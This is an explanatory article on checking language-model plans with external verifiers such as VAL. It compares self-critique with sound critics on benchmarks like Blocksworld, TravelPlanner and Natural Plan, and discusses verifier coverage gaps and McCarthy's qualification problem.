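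Much of the improvement depended on the critique prompt. It contained the PDDL domain file and instructions to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, check them against the current state and write out the resulting state. This is VAL's procedure, carried out in text. On 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks, Gemini started at about 56% and reached 79.5% with the full prompt. Without the domain file, it reached 74.4%. When the researchers also removed the numbered steps, it reached 64.0%, and when they asked only for a chain-of-thought check, it reached 57.5%. This may explain why a general request to think step by step helped GPT-4 so little in Blocksworld, though the two studies also differ in the model, the examples and the use of PDDL.

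Gemini's remaining errors were mostly false positives, and false negatives were very rare. GPT-4 had the opposite problem with colourings. But according to Bohnet and colleagues, a 2023 study by Valmeekam and two coauthors stressed false positives when GPT-4 criticised its own Blocksworld plans. So even where the scores in the table are nearly equal, a failed self-critique loop may return a wrong plan, while a failed loop with VAL returns none.

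### Newer models as judges of plans

By 2025, a stronger model could judge PlanBench plans almost perfectly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 English descriptions of problems and plans and asked whether each plan was valid. GPT-4o was right 80.4% of the time and rejected 32% of the valid plans. GPT-5, set to low reasoning effort, was right 99.6% of the time, and 99.65% of the plans it accepted were valid.

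The models also translated each plan into a formal description for a model checker, a program that tests whether a system can violate a stated property. This made the results worse. With GPT-5 as translator, the checker gave no verdict on 6.9% of the plans and was right on 95.9% of the others. GPT-5's description sometimes passed the check without fully reflecting the plan. A model checker is exact about the file it receives, but a language model wrote a new file for every plan, so the system kept the translator's errors and added syntax failures.

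GPT-5's accuracy on short plans in familiar domains may not carry over to harder problems. PlanBench problems are far easier than the ones on which Corrêa and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with classical planners. Cheaper models can also be inconsistent judges, whereas VAL gives the same verdict on a plan every time. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini judged the same set of GPT-5.4 plans three times. The measured success rate varied between runs by 6.8 percentage points on average over seven tasks, and by 12 points on meeting planning.

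In *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) proved that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn to check long plans after training only on short ones. The result holds under a formal model of training, for domains that are "well-formed", meaning that each effect of an action always changes something. Blocksworld's four actions fit that description. Picking up a block, for example, always changes "hand empty" from true to false. To determine whether the hand is empty at some point in the plan, the network only has to count how many earlier actions filled it and how many emptied it, and transformers are good at counting.

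In other domains, an action may add a fact that already holds. Two "switch on" actions followed by one "switch off" leave a lamp off, so counting gives the wrong answer. The network has to find the last action that affected the lamp. Sarrof and colleagues proved that some domains of this kind fall outside the class for which they could guarantee success, and transformers generally fail on such tasks when inputs are longer than those in training. The theorem shows that a transformer can check plans in some domains by computation, without having seen anything similar of that length, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 or any other commercial model has learned the counting method.

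### When generator and verifier make the same mistakes

Even an accurate verifier adds little if it misses the particular errors that the generator makes. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measure this with a quantity they call verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) - P(\text{correct}).$$

The gain from resampling until the verifier accepts, with no limit on attempts, is the percentage of accepted answers that are correct minus the percentage of all answers that are correct. Of GPT-4's 100 Blocksworld plans, 55 were correct. GPT-4 accepted 70, of which 53 (76%) were correct, so the gain is about 21 percentage points. For colouring, the error rates in the separate test imply a loss of about 5 points, meaning that a colouring GPT-4 had approved would be less likely to be correct than one it hadn't checked.

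Lu and colleagues evaluated 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, mathematics and factual questions. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when a model from a different family did. Models accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike. Training in reasoning made the Qwen models better at solving problems and at checking other families' answers, but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

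One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek-R1 family, but in only 1–2% of those from older models. These counts don't measure how good the checks were. If so, the mistakes left in the final answer would be ones the model's own checks tend to miss, and the same model would miss many of them again on a second look.

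The generator's strength also matters. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o judge one another's answers to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in English. Problem difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers recognised correct answers, which they did more often on easy problems, while the generator's strength mainly affected how often they caught wrong ones. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. To keep difficulty from distorting this comparison, the researchers used only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong.

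Verifiers did worse as the generator improved, and case studies by Zhou and colleagues suggest a reason. Weak models contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while a strong model that makes an early mistake tends to reason consistently from it. A better verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, and with the strongest generators, GPT-4o was hardly more useful as a verifier than a model with 7 billion parameters. The two reasoning models they tested as verifiers caught more errors on easy problems, but also did worse as the generator improved.

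None of these problems involved PDDL plans, where the effect may be smaller. An action whose precondition fails is wrong however convincing the rest of the plan is, and a verifier that tracks the state step by step will find it. The risk is greater for requirements that call for judgement, such as whether an itinerary leaves enough time to cross a city.

The GPT-4 study gives an early hint of the same bias. Its Game of 24 counts imply that GPT-4 accepted 25 of its own 71 wrong expressions, but only 295 of 3,000 wrong ones that the researchers had constructed. However, GPT-4's own mistakes might have been harder for any verifier to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates these explanations for questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them, and the analysis adjusted for lenient verifiers and for errors that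 are hard for any model to spot. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the verifier had produced it.

Training may reduce the problem. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models became much more accurate at checking their own solutions after being trained to do so, and could also judge another model's solutions.

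### What survives of the 2024 argument

The unqualified claim that language models can't check plans was based on results from GPT-4, some of them obtained with prompts that didn't tell it how to check. The argument from retrieval has also weakened. It implies that the difficulty of checking makes no difference to a language model, which gives no reason to expect larger gains from checking on problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. But Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku and 3SAT, a standard logic problem, than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

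There is still good reason to use an external verifier where a sound one exists. GPT-5's 99.6% is an average over one collection of plans, and we can't tell in advance which of its approvals are wrong. VAL is sound for every plan written in the PDDL it supports, so it detects an unmet precondition however capable the plan's generator is. VAL also uses almost no compute, while a language model has to write out every state and is still less reliable.

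Adding a critic to an agent does not guarantee an improvement either. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports 1,800 episodes in which a hidden PDDL model judged each plan or action. When agents had to act step by step, neither a critic nor a memory of past reflections improved on ReAct, a simpler design that alternates reasoning with actions. Across all set-ups, the systems recognised an impossible task in fewer than 10% of cases. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is well behind the best of 2026, so stronger models may do better.

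Many requirements have no equivalent of VAL, so a language model may be the only automatic verifier available for them. The evidence favours choosing a model from a different family than the generator, giving it explicit steps to follow, and measuring how often it accepts the generator's mistakes. Overall accuracy can look good even when a verifier rejects everything, as GPT-4 did with colourings.

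## What the loop gains when the verifier is given

A loop with a sound verifier never returns a wrong plan, though it may return none, so most experiments measure how many more problems it solves than the language model does on its first attempt. Some also report the cost of the extra attempts.

### Four scheduling tasks

Gundawar and colleagues ran their ten-round loop on 180 TravelPlanner requests and on the 3,600 problems of Natural Plan, a Google benchmark with three tasks. In trip planning, the model must find a route through three to ten cities using only direct flights, with a set number of days in each city and fixed events on the way. In meeting planning, it must schedule meetings with as many friends as possible, and in calendar scheduling, it must find a time when everyone is free. The prompts supplied all the necessary data, and the benchmarks' own scoring code served as the critics.

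| Solved at first attempt → within ten rounds | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

Every score rose, but by very different amounts. On trip planning, GPT-4o started behind the smaller GPT-4o-mini and gained 37 points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 39% and gained fewer than eight. GPT-4o may have been repeating one mistake that a short message could correct, since it improved little on the hardest trips, going from 0 correct plans out of 200 to 6 on those with ten cities. On the same trips, Claude went from 8 to 15, and GPT-4o-mini solved none with or without the critics.

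In the other tasks, the loop helped more with the hardest problems. With it, Claude solved 12 of the 60 TravelPlanner requests with the most constraints, up from 0, and 32 of the 100 meeting problems with ten people, up from 11. GPT-4o-mini also scored higher on TravelPlanner in the loop (15%) than with chain-of-thought prompting (2.2%) or ReAct (0%).

### Changes to the basic loop

The same study changed one part of the loop at a time, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. Baselines differ between experiments, so the table shows each result with its own baseline.

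| Change | Task and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete rejected lodgings from later prompts | TravelPlanner, GPT-4o-mini | 12.2% | 12.7% |
| Delete rejected lodgings from later prompts | TravelPlanner, GPT-4o | 21.1% | 36.1% |
| Ask for several plans per round | Calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini | 61.6% | 87.4% |
| Add "Think step-by-step" | Calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini | 61.6% | 68.5% |

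Both models' TravelPlanner baselines here are five problems out of 180 lower than in the main results. Since runs can differ by that much, GPT-4o-mini's gain of about one problem from filtering is meaningless. GPT-4o's gain of 27 problems is much too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

Asking for several plans at once raised the score on the first prompt from 36.9% to 45.2%. After that, each rejected plan could lead to several new ones, so the critics could check far more than ten candidates. Part of the 26-point gain must come from this larger number of attempts.

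Gundawar and colleagues also added earlier failed plans to the backprompt in calendar-scheduling runs of 50 rounds. Accuracy rose with the number of failed plans included, but only a little beyond ten. Including the critics' comments on those plans made no significant difference. Leaving out duplicate plans lowered accuracy, for no obvious reason.

All the main experiments used temperature 0, at which a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the loop usually gets a new plan only if the prompt changes. Feedback and lists of failures both change the prompt, so they could help even if the model made little use of their content. No variant sampled ten varied answers without feedback, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain came from trying again.

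### Extra attempts or better feedback?

Lee, Fischer and colleagues (2025) made that comparison at Google DeepMind in *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking*. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash a program that scores plans and describes their faults, then tried three ways of using up to 800 candidate plans per problem. One method drew independent answers until the program accepted one. Another started from ten plans and revised each for 80 rounds with feedback.

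The third method, evolutionary search, keeps four separate pools of plans. In each pool, it prompts the model to combine and correct plans, choosing higher-scoring ones more often, and it regularly copies the best plans from one pool to the next. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the average cost per problem at October 2024 prices.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash | TravelPlanner | Trip planning | Meeting planning |
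|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5.6% | 20.6% | 20.8% |
| Independent attempts | 55.6% ($0.47) | 77.2% ($0.10) | 69.4% ($0.39) |
| Revision with feedback | 82.8% ($2.75) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 62.0% ($2.53) |
| Evolutionary search | 95.6% ($0.29) | 96.2% ($0.17) | 85.0% ($0.52) |

On trip and meeting planning, independent attempts did slightly better than revision and cost 3% to 15% as much. Revision is expensive because its prompts are long. On TravelPlanner, it used about 36 million input tokens per problem, compared with 4 million for independent attempts.

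Feedback mattered much more on TravelPlanner. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the requests omit some rules, for example that the trip must end in the city where it began and that no restaurant may appear twice. Without feedback, a model can satisfy these rules only by luck or common sense. With one other feature of the evolutionary search already disabled, removing the written feedback lowered the TravelPlanner score from 91.1% to 76.1%, even though the program still scored every plan.

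With the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, the evolutionary search solved the remaining TravelPlanner problems. On the benchmark's separate test set, the two models together solved 999 of 1,000 problems. So by January 2025, models without special training in reasoning could solve almost all of TravelPlanner, given an exact evaluator and a good search method, far more than such models had solved in ten rounds of the basic loop.

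### o1 in the loop

In October 2024, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reported how o1-preview, the first public version of OpenAI's o1, did on harder problems. The Blocksworld problems had 6 to 20 blocks and needed plans of at least 20 steps. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible. The researchers stopped a run after ten rounds, or earlier if the scores levelled off or the cost grew too high.

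| o1-preview | Problems | Alone | In the loop | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans | 110 | 23.7% ($52) | 98.2% ($139) | 7 |
| Sokoban | 55 | 12.7% ($43) | 43.6% ($203) | 7 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 50 | 64% ($27) | 94% ($56) | 10 |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 10% ($68) | 65% ($432) | 10 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 200 | 4% ($131) | 15.5% ($535) | 4 |

The loop made the total cost much higher but changed the cost per solved problem less. On TravelPlanner, it was $3.79 for o1-preview alone and $3.69 in the loop. On Blocksworld, it fell from $2.00 to $1.29, while on Sokoban it rose from about $6 to $8.50. Without a verifier, the user would also have to work out which 18 of the 180 trip plans were correct.

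The study did not test resampling without feedback, but we can estimate the most it could have achieved. If o1-preview had a 23.7% chance of solving each long Blocksworld problem on every attempt, seven independent attempts would solve about 85% of the problems. This is an upper limit, because some problems were surely harder than others, which would lower the figure. The loop solved 98.2%, so the content of the feedback very probably helped. On the other four tasks, the loop's scores were at or below the corresponding limit, to within half a point, so repeated attempts alone might explain them.

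The smaller o1-mini improved from 1.7% to 41.1% on TravelPlanner and from 50% to 84% on graph colouring. But it reached only 10% on the long Blocksworld problems and rose only from 10.9% to 12.7% on Sokoban. Its verifiers were equally reliable, so the weak point was its ability to propose or repair long plans.

A cheap model in a long loop can compete with a more expensive model used once. On calendar scheduling, o1-mini alone solved 94% of the problems for $2.70, while GPT-4o-mini in a loop of up to 50 rounds solved 97% for $2.48.

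When a classical planner accepts the problem, it is a much better choice than either. On PlanBench's standard sets, o1-preview solved 97.8% of Blocksworld problems and 94% of Logistics problems, taking an average of 40 and 84 seconds per problem. With random strings for names, its scores fell to 37.3% and 52%. Fast Downward again solved every problem, this time in about 0.12 seconds each, on a personal computer and at almost no cost. The o1 experiments cost the researchers more than $4,000.

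*Planning in Strawberry Fields* also tested o1-preview on 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals. The model labelled 27 as impossible, gave an empty plan for 19 and wrote a full plan for the other 54. A sound verifier would reject all 54 plans, but the loop would still not show that the goals were impossible.

### How well models plan in 2026

Reasoning models have since improved so much that the scores above say little about current systems. The 360 problems that Corrêa and colleagues used include Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro's total of 245 hides large differences between domains:

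| Solved, out of 45 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | 44 | 23 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 29 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 |
| Rovers | 16 | 31 |

Gemini did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Spanner and Childsnack. In four of the eight domains, its reasoning text showed that it had recognised the disguised problem from its structure, so it may have relied on recall of the domain. But in the other four, it solved 141 problems with the original names and only seven fewer with disguised names, which is hard to explain by recall.

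Gemini failed on 115 of the 360 problems, so a verifier would still have had much to reject. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL only for scoring and did not return its feedback to the models, so their results don't show how many of those failures a loop would repair. Lower computing requirements remain a reason to prefer a planner for such problems. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, one of the models compared, needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory.

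Progress on TravelPlanner is harder to judge because recent studies often use old models. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026), from November, uses the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its refinement loop raised the share of fully correct plans from 25% to 35% in one comparison and from 20% to 45% in another. *ATLAS* (2025), a system of cooperating language-model agents that take the constraints into account, reached 44.4% on the validation set. These scores are all far below the 95.6% that Gemini 1.5 Flash achieved with an exact evaluator, although the systems also differ in other ways.

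### When a solver replaces the verifier

Many newer comparisons of planning with and without outside help use a solver. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, language models write a PDDL description of the problem, a planner searches for a plan, and the models correct the description using error messages from the planner and a validator.

| % solved | GPT-5.4 alone | With solver | Gemini 3 Flash alone | With solver |
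|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, average of four tasks | 27.8 | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash had almost no room to improve on PlanBench. GPT-5.4's score without the solver is suspiciously low, since the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same four tasks. GPT-5.4 was probably running with little or no reasoning. The percentages are also less exact than VAL's, because they depend on GPT-5-mini's inconsistent verdicts.

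The trip-planning scores reflect different ways of counting days. Natural Plan counts a day of travel towards the stay in both cities, while the study found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only towards the stay in the departure city. GPT-5.4 may well have done the same, and the solver could not correct the error because it used the model's interpretation of the request. A verifier that applied the benchmark's rule could have corrected it with one message. Similar feedback may explain GPT-4o's jump from 3.4% to 40% in the 2024 loop, where one critic checked the length of each stay.

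*SokoBench* shows the same weakness in a simple puzzle. The player stands at one end of a corridor one square wide, the goal is at the other end, and a box lies between them. The solution is to keep moving in one direction, so the only difficulty is counting the squares. *SokoBench* tests DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares in four orientations.

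Accuracy fell sharply once the solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. Monti and his coauthors think small counting errors accumulate. For example, if a model has a 2% chance of losing count at each square, it will count 25 squares correctly about 60% of the time but 100 squares only about 13% of the time.

They then tested GPT-5-mini in a set-up they call LLM-Modulo, where the model writes only the task file and a planner finds the solution. In the o1 study, o1 wrote the plans and the verifier only checked them, although the paper describes that study as using an external planner too.

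The solver improved results modestly. In 320 runs, the model made only seven syntax errors, and most of the other failures came from well-formed files that described a corridor of the wrong length. The planner then returned a plan that was correct for the corridor in the file but not for the real one. In the original LLM-Modulo design, a verifier with access to the real map would have simulated the moves, found that the box stopped short of the goal and rejected the plan. It could also have reported how many squares were left, which is the information a model needs if it counts poorly.

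Adding a solver can even lower a good model's score. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* tested its pipeline on the longest corridors, from 90 to 100 squares. With the pipeline, GPT-5's score rose from 34% to 40%, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 20%. The Gemini models could usually write out the moves correctly, so translating the puzzle into PDDL mainly added a step where they could make mistakes.

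### When the generator is nearly always right

On some problems, the best models of late 2026 produce no invalid plans for a verifier to reject. Cheng and Ling (2026), in *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles*, tested seven models on four-by-four sliding puzzles, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order using one empty space. Some boards had up to three blocked squares, and the shortest solutions took between 10 and 40 moves. Each model made three attempts at 320 boards, with no tools or feedback.

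| | Plans that reach the goal | Shortest possible plans | Average extra moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 26.7% | 8.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 24.0% | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 10.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.2% | 0% | 30.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.5% | 0% | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 0% | 19.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.0% | 0.8% | 19.8 |

The top three models also produced a working plan for each of 80 further boards that needed 50 or 60 moves. A loop that checked only whether the plan worked would not have changed their scores, because it would have accepted every first attempt. It could still have helped the other four models, whose failed plans mostly consisted of legal moves that did not reach the goal.

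If a generator is right 99% of the time, a verifier can add at most one percentage point to the share of problems solved. It can still catch the 100 wrong plans in every 10,000, and replacing them takes only about 1% more calls to the generator. Since a check like VAL's takes almost no compute, whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on the harm a wrong plan would do. This reason for checking remains even after a perfect test score, because a model that solved all 320 boards it was tested on could still fail on almost 1% of similar ones.

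A verifier could also check the quality of a plan. The prompt asked for the shortest solution, but even GPT-6 Astra found it only about a quarter of the time, and on the longest boards its plans averaged 71 unnecessary moves. For these puzzles, a program can add up how far each tile is from its place. Each move brings at most one tile one square closer, so no solution can be shorter than this sum. A critic could compare the plan's length with the sum and prompt the model for a shorter plan.

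Cheng and Ling chose boards on which the length of the shortest solution equals the sum, so there the critic's objection would always be right. On most boards, some tiles have to move away from their places first, so the shortest plan may be longer than the sum. A program that must prove that no shorter plan exists usually has to search for one, so checking a plan loses much of its advantage over finding one.

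Planning tasks with many requirements leave more errors to catch. *PlanningBench* (2026), which is unrelated to PlanBench, scores each plan against a checklist. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, met 92.4% of the items on average but the whole checklist in only 63.2% of tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro met 88.4% of the items on average and the whole checklist in 53.3% of tasks. A plan that fails only one or two items is a good candidate for repair if a verifier checks those items.

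## The coverage problem: what a set of verifiers can leave out

No loop can reliably repair an error that none of its verifiers checks for. Suppose a traveller has $1,400 to spend. One verifier accepts flights that cost up to $800, and another accepts lodging that costs up to $800. Both are sound, since each accepts only plans that meet its own rule. But a trip with $750 flights and a $750 room passes both checks even though it costs $1,500, because neither verifier checks the total.

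To define the gap exactly, let $G$ be the set of plans that are in fact good, meaning that they would do everything the user needs if someone carried them out. As before, $A_i$ is the set of plans that critic $i$ accepts, and $S_i$ is the set of plans that really meet the requirement it checks. The loop can release any plan in

$$A = A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n.$$

The false positives are the plans in $A$ but not in $G$, and the false negatives are the plans in $G$ but not in $A$. If every critic is sound, every plan in $A$ meets all $n$ requirements, but that alone doesn't put $A$ inside $G$. A full guarantee also needs

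$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n \subseteq G,$$

which means that the critics' rules together imply everything the user requires. The two spending rules fail this test because they don't imply a total of $1,400 or less. If each critic also accepts every plan that meets its rule, the second condition is necessary too. Any plan that meets all the rules without being good will then get through as soon as the generator proposes it.

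A set of critics can enforce a requirement without a separate critic for it. In Blocksworld, no rule limits the hand to one block, but no valid plan has it holding two, because both actions that fill the hand require it to be empty. The number of critics is therefore a poor measure of coverage. Adding a critic can only shrink $A$, so it never creates a false positive, but it creates false negatives if the new critic rejects good plans.

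How often users receive a wrong plan also depends on the generator. The missing check on the total cost does no harm if the model never proposes expensive rooms, but another model with the same two critics might exceed the budget on every trip.

### Five sources of error

A critic has no direct access to the trip. It applies a programmed rule $c_i$ to a translation $t_i(p)$ of the plan $p$, using a record $\hat{w}$ of the relevant facts, and accepts the plan if

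$$c_i(t_i(p), \hat{w}) = \text{true}.$$

The user needs the plan itself to work in the real world, but the rule, the translation and the record can each be wrong, and some requirements may have no critic.

| Source of error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A rule nobody wrote | No critic checks whether the traveller needs a visa | False positive |
| A rule written wrongly | A critic compares a three-night minimum stay with the trip's three days instead of its two nights | False positive |
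| A false model of the world | The timetable lists a train that no longer runs | False positive |
| A mistranslated plan | A 12:30 am departure becomes 12:30 pm, so a traveller who arrives at 11 am seems to catch the train | False positive |
| A rule that is too narrow | Two routes are valid, but the critic accepts only one | False negative |

The critics for Natural Plan's meeting task may not check its goal, which is to meet as many friends as possible. Gundawar and colleagues describe the only critic, apart from the format check, as testing whether each meeting is feasible. By that description, a schedule that includes one friend out of ten would pass. *Roles with Rails* (2026), which also uses Natural Plan, lists the number of valid meetings in a stored route among the quantities used to calculate the benchmark's score. So either the critic made a comparison that Gundawar and colleagues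 don't mention, or the loop could approve schedules that the benchmark would mark wrong. A real traveller has no stored route, so to establish that no other friend would fit in, a program would generally have to search for a better schedule, which is the job the loop gave to the generator.

Programming has a clear example of a wrongly written rule. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used MBPP+ in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. MBPP+ is a benchmark of short programming tasks that adds tests to an older set. On 28 tasks, every program that passed the older tests failed the added ones, whichever model had written it. The main cause was an output-comparison function that raised exceptions on large numbers. The researchers spotted the fault because no program passed the added tests on those tasks. A function that wrongly approved a few programs would have been much harder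 to notice.

A critic can apply a correct rule and still approve a bad plan if its model of the world is wrong. For example, TravelPlanner apparently lists a Brooklyn room under Myrtle Beach, so a critic that applies the right rule about location could approve a room in the wrong state. More critics won't help if they all read the same database, but an independent source, such as the host's current listing, might.

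If a plan is mistranslated, the checker may be sound for the file it reads, but the translator and checker together are not sound for the plan. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) reports a related failure in a system for solving mathematical problems. The system's verifier gave the right result on all 42 of its test cases, but a language model supplied its subproblems and sometimes broke the original problem down wrongly, so the verifier then checked work on the wrong question.

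Errors of this kind may be common when a language model does the translating. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and cite one benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into PDDL had the right meaning. They describe such translations as usually well formed, so a syntax critic would miss most of the errors. These figures don't give an error rate for LLM-Modulo translators, because they come from a single benchmark and because turning a finished plan into a list of actions is probably easier than writing a PDDL description.

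The evaluator for Natural Plan's calendar task compared each answer with one stored meeting time, although some problems had several valid times. Gundawar and colleagues changed it to accept all of them. With the original evaluator in the loop, a model that correctly proposed 2 pm might have abandoned that answer after the evaluator rejected it for not matching a stored time of 10 am.

Natural Plan's trip scorer also relies on a stored answer. As *Roles with Rails* describes it, the scorer compares the cities and lengths of stay in order, and gives no exact-match credit after the first mismatch. This does no harm when only one route is possible. In a ten-city example from Gundawar and colleagues, the fixed dates and direct flights leave only one route, which goes from London to Budapest, Prague and then Valencia. If there were also a direct flight from Budapest to Valencia, the traveller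 could visit Prague before Budapest, but the scorer would still accept only the stored route. The trip critics that Gundawar and colleagues describe would accept both routes, because they check the flights, dates and lengths of stay instead.

Narrow scoring distorts results more as models improve. Suppose a scorer wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers. On 100 problems, a model that is right 60% of the time will appear to make about 42 errors, of which about 2 are correct answers that the scorer rejected. A model that is right 98% of the time will appear to make about 5 errors, of which about 3 are correct answers. This could soon matter for Natural Plan, which *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* describes as already saturated by large models such as Gemini 3 Flash.

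### The qualification problem

Outside closed puzzles, it is difficult to close the gap by writing rules that cover everything, because the conditions for an action to succeed seem to have no end. AI researchers have known this since the 1970s, and they call the difficulty of stating all the conditions the qualification problem.

Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II* traces the qualification problem to McCarthy's *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). McCarthy asked what must be true for someone to cross a river in a diesel boat. Among other things, a passing hawk must not drop a cow turd onto the exhaust stack, and nothing else unforeseen may go wrong. His better-known example is a car that won't start because there is a potato in its tailpipe.

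McCarthy developed the point with a puzzle in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowboat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who won't accept the puzzle's unstated limits and suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream. When the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter. When the solver hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

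Both kinds of objection apply to a plan verifier. If there is a bridge, a verifier that allows only boat crossings will reject a good plan. If the boat leaks, a verifier with no rule about leaks will accept a bad one. Adding a rule about leaks fixes that error, but the verifier would still accept a plan that uses a boat with no oars.

McCarthy proposed formalising the way people jump to conclusions. For example, a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and the reasoner assumes that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. If the reasoner then learns that the boat leaks, it withdraws its conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because adding a premise never invalidates a proof. McCarthy noted that the assumption serves as a rule of inference in a puzzle but is only a conjecture in life.

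A PDDL domain file implicitly relies on the same assumption. VAL can prove that a plan works according to the file, but expecting the plan to work in practice means assuming that the listed preconditions cover every obstacle that will arise.

Ginsberg and Smith distinguish three difficulties: the language may be unable to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, or checking them all may take too much computation. They worked on the second and third. Their method works out what the world would be like after an action, then tests the result against general constraints, such as that two objects can't be in the same place. With $n$ blocks, that one constraint replaces a list of about $n^2$ forbidden moves, because each block has to stay out of every other block's place.

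The general constraint can also be more accurate. Suppose blocks A and B are joined like a dumbbell, and someone wants to move A to where B is now. A rule that the destination must be empty forbids this, although B would move out of the way. If the program calculates the result first, it finds no collision and allows the move. If a third block stands where B would end up, the constraint rejects the move.

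Critics for plans can work the same way, by testing outcomes instead of listing known mistakes. A $1,400 cap on the total price rules out every combination of flights and rooms above that price, including ones the designer never considered. But someone still has to think of the constraint, and constraints don't always settle what an action will do. Knowing that an engine can't run with a blocked exhaust doesn't determine whether the potato stops the car or the exhaust blows the potato out. Ginsberg and Smith's method therefore requires the designer to specify which constraints can block each action. It also doesn't address conditions that the language can't express.

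Another suggestion was to use probabilities to handle unlikely obstacles. McCarthy objected that people plan for the normal case before they have even thought of a sea monster, let alone estimated its probability. This is a good objection to assigning a probability to every possible obstacle in advance. It is weaker for tasks that people repeat many times, because a company can count how often approved trips go wrong without listing the reasons beforehand.

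### The dispute over "guaranteed correct"

In the abstract of their scheduling study, Gundawar and colleagues call every output of the LLM-Modulo system "guaranteed correct". In the introduction, they make the weaker claim that every solution passed the critics' checks. The two claims are equivalent only if those checks cover every requirement a correct solution must meet. They assume this in the abstract when they specify "a complete set of sound verifiers".

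The experiment could not test that assumption, because the critics came from the benchmarks' own scoring code. Let $B$ be the set of plans that a benchmark marks as correct. If the loop uses the same rules to decide which plans to release, then $A = B$, and the benchmark will mark every released plan as correct. This would be true however many requirements the rules left out, so it doesn't show whether $A$ lies inside $G$.

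The study did expose the calendar evaluator's narrow rule. Researchers can find this kind of fault by reading through failures, since anyone who checks the calendars can see that a meeting time marked wrong is valid. Plans that break a missing rule are counted as successes, which people have less reason to check.

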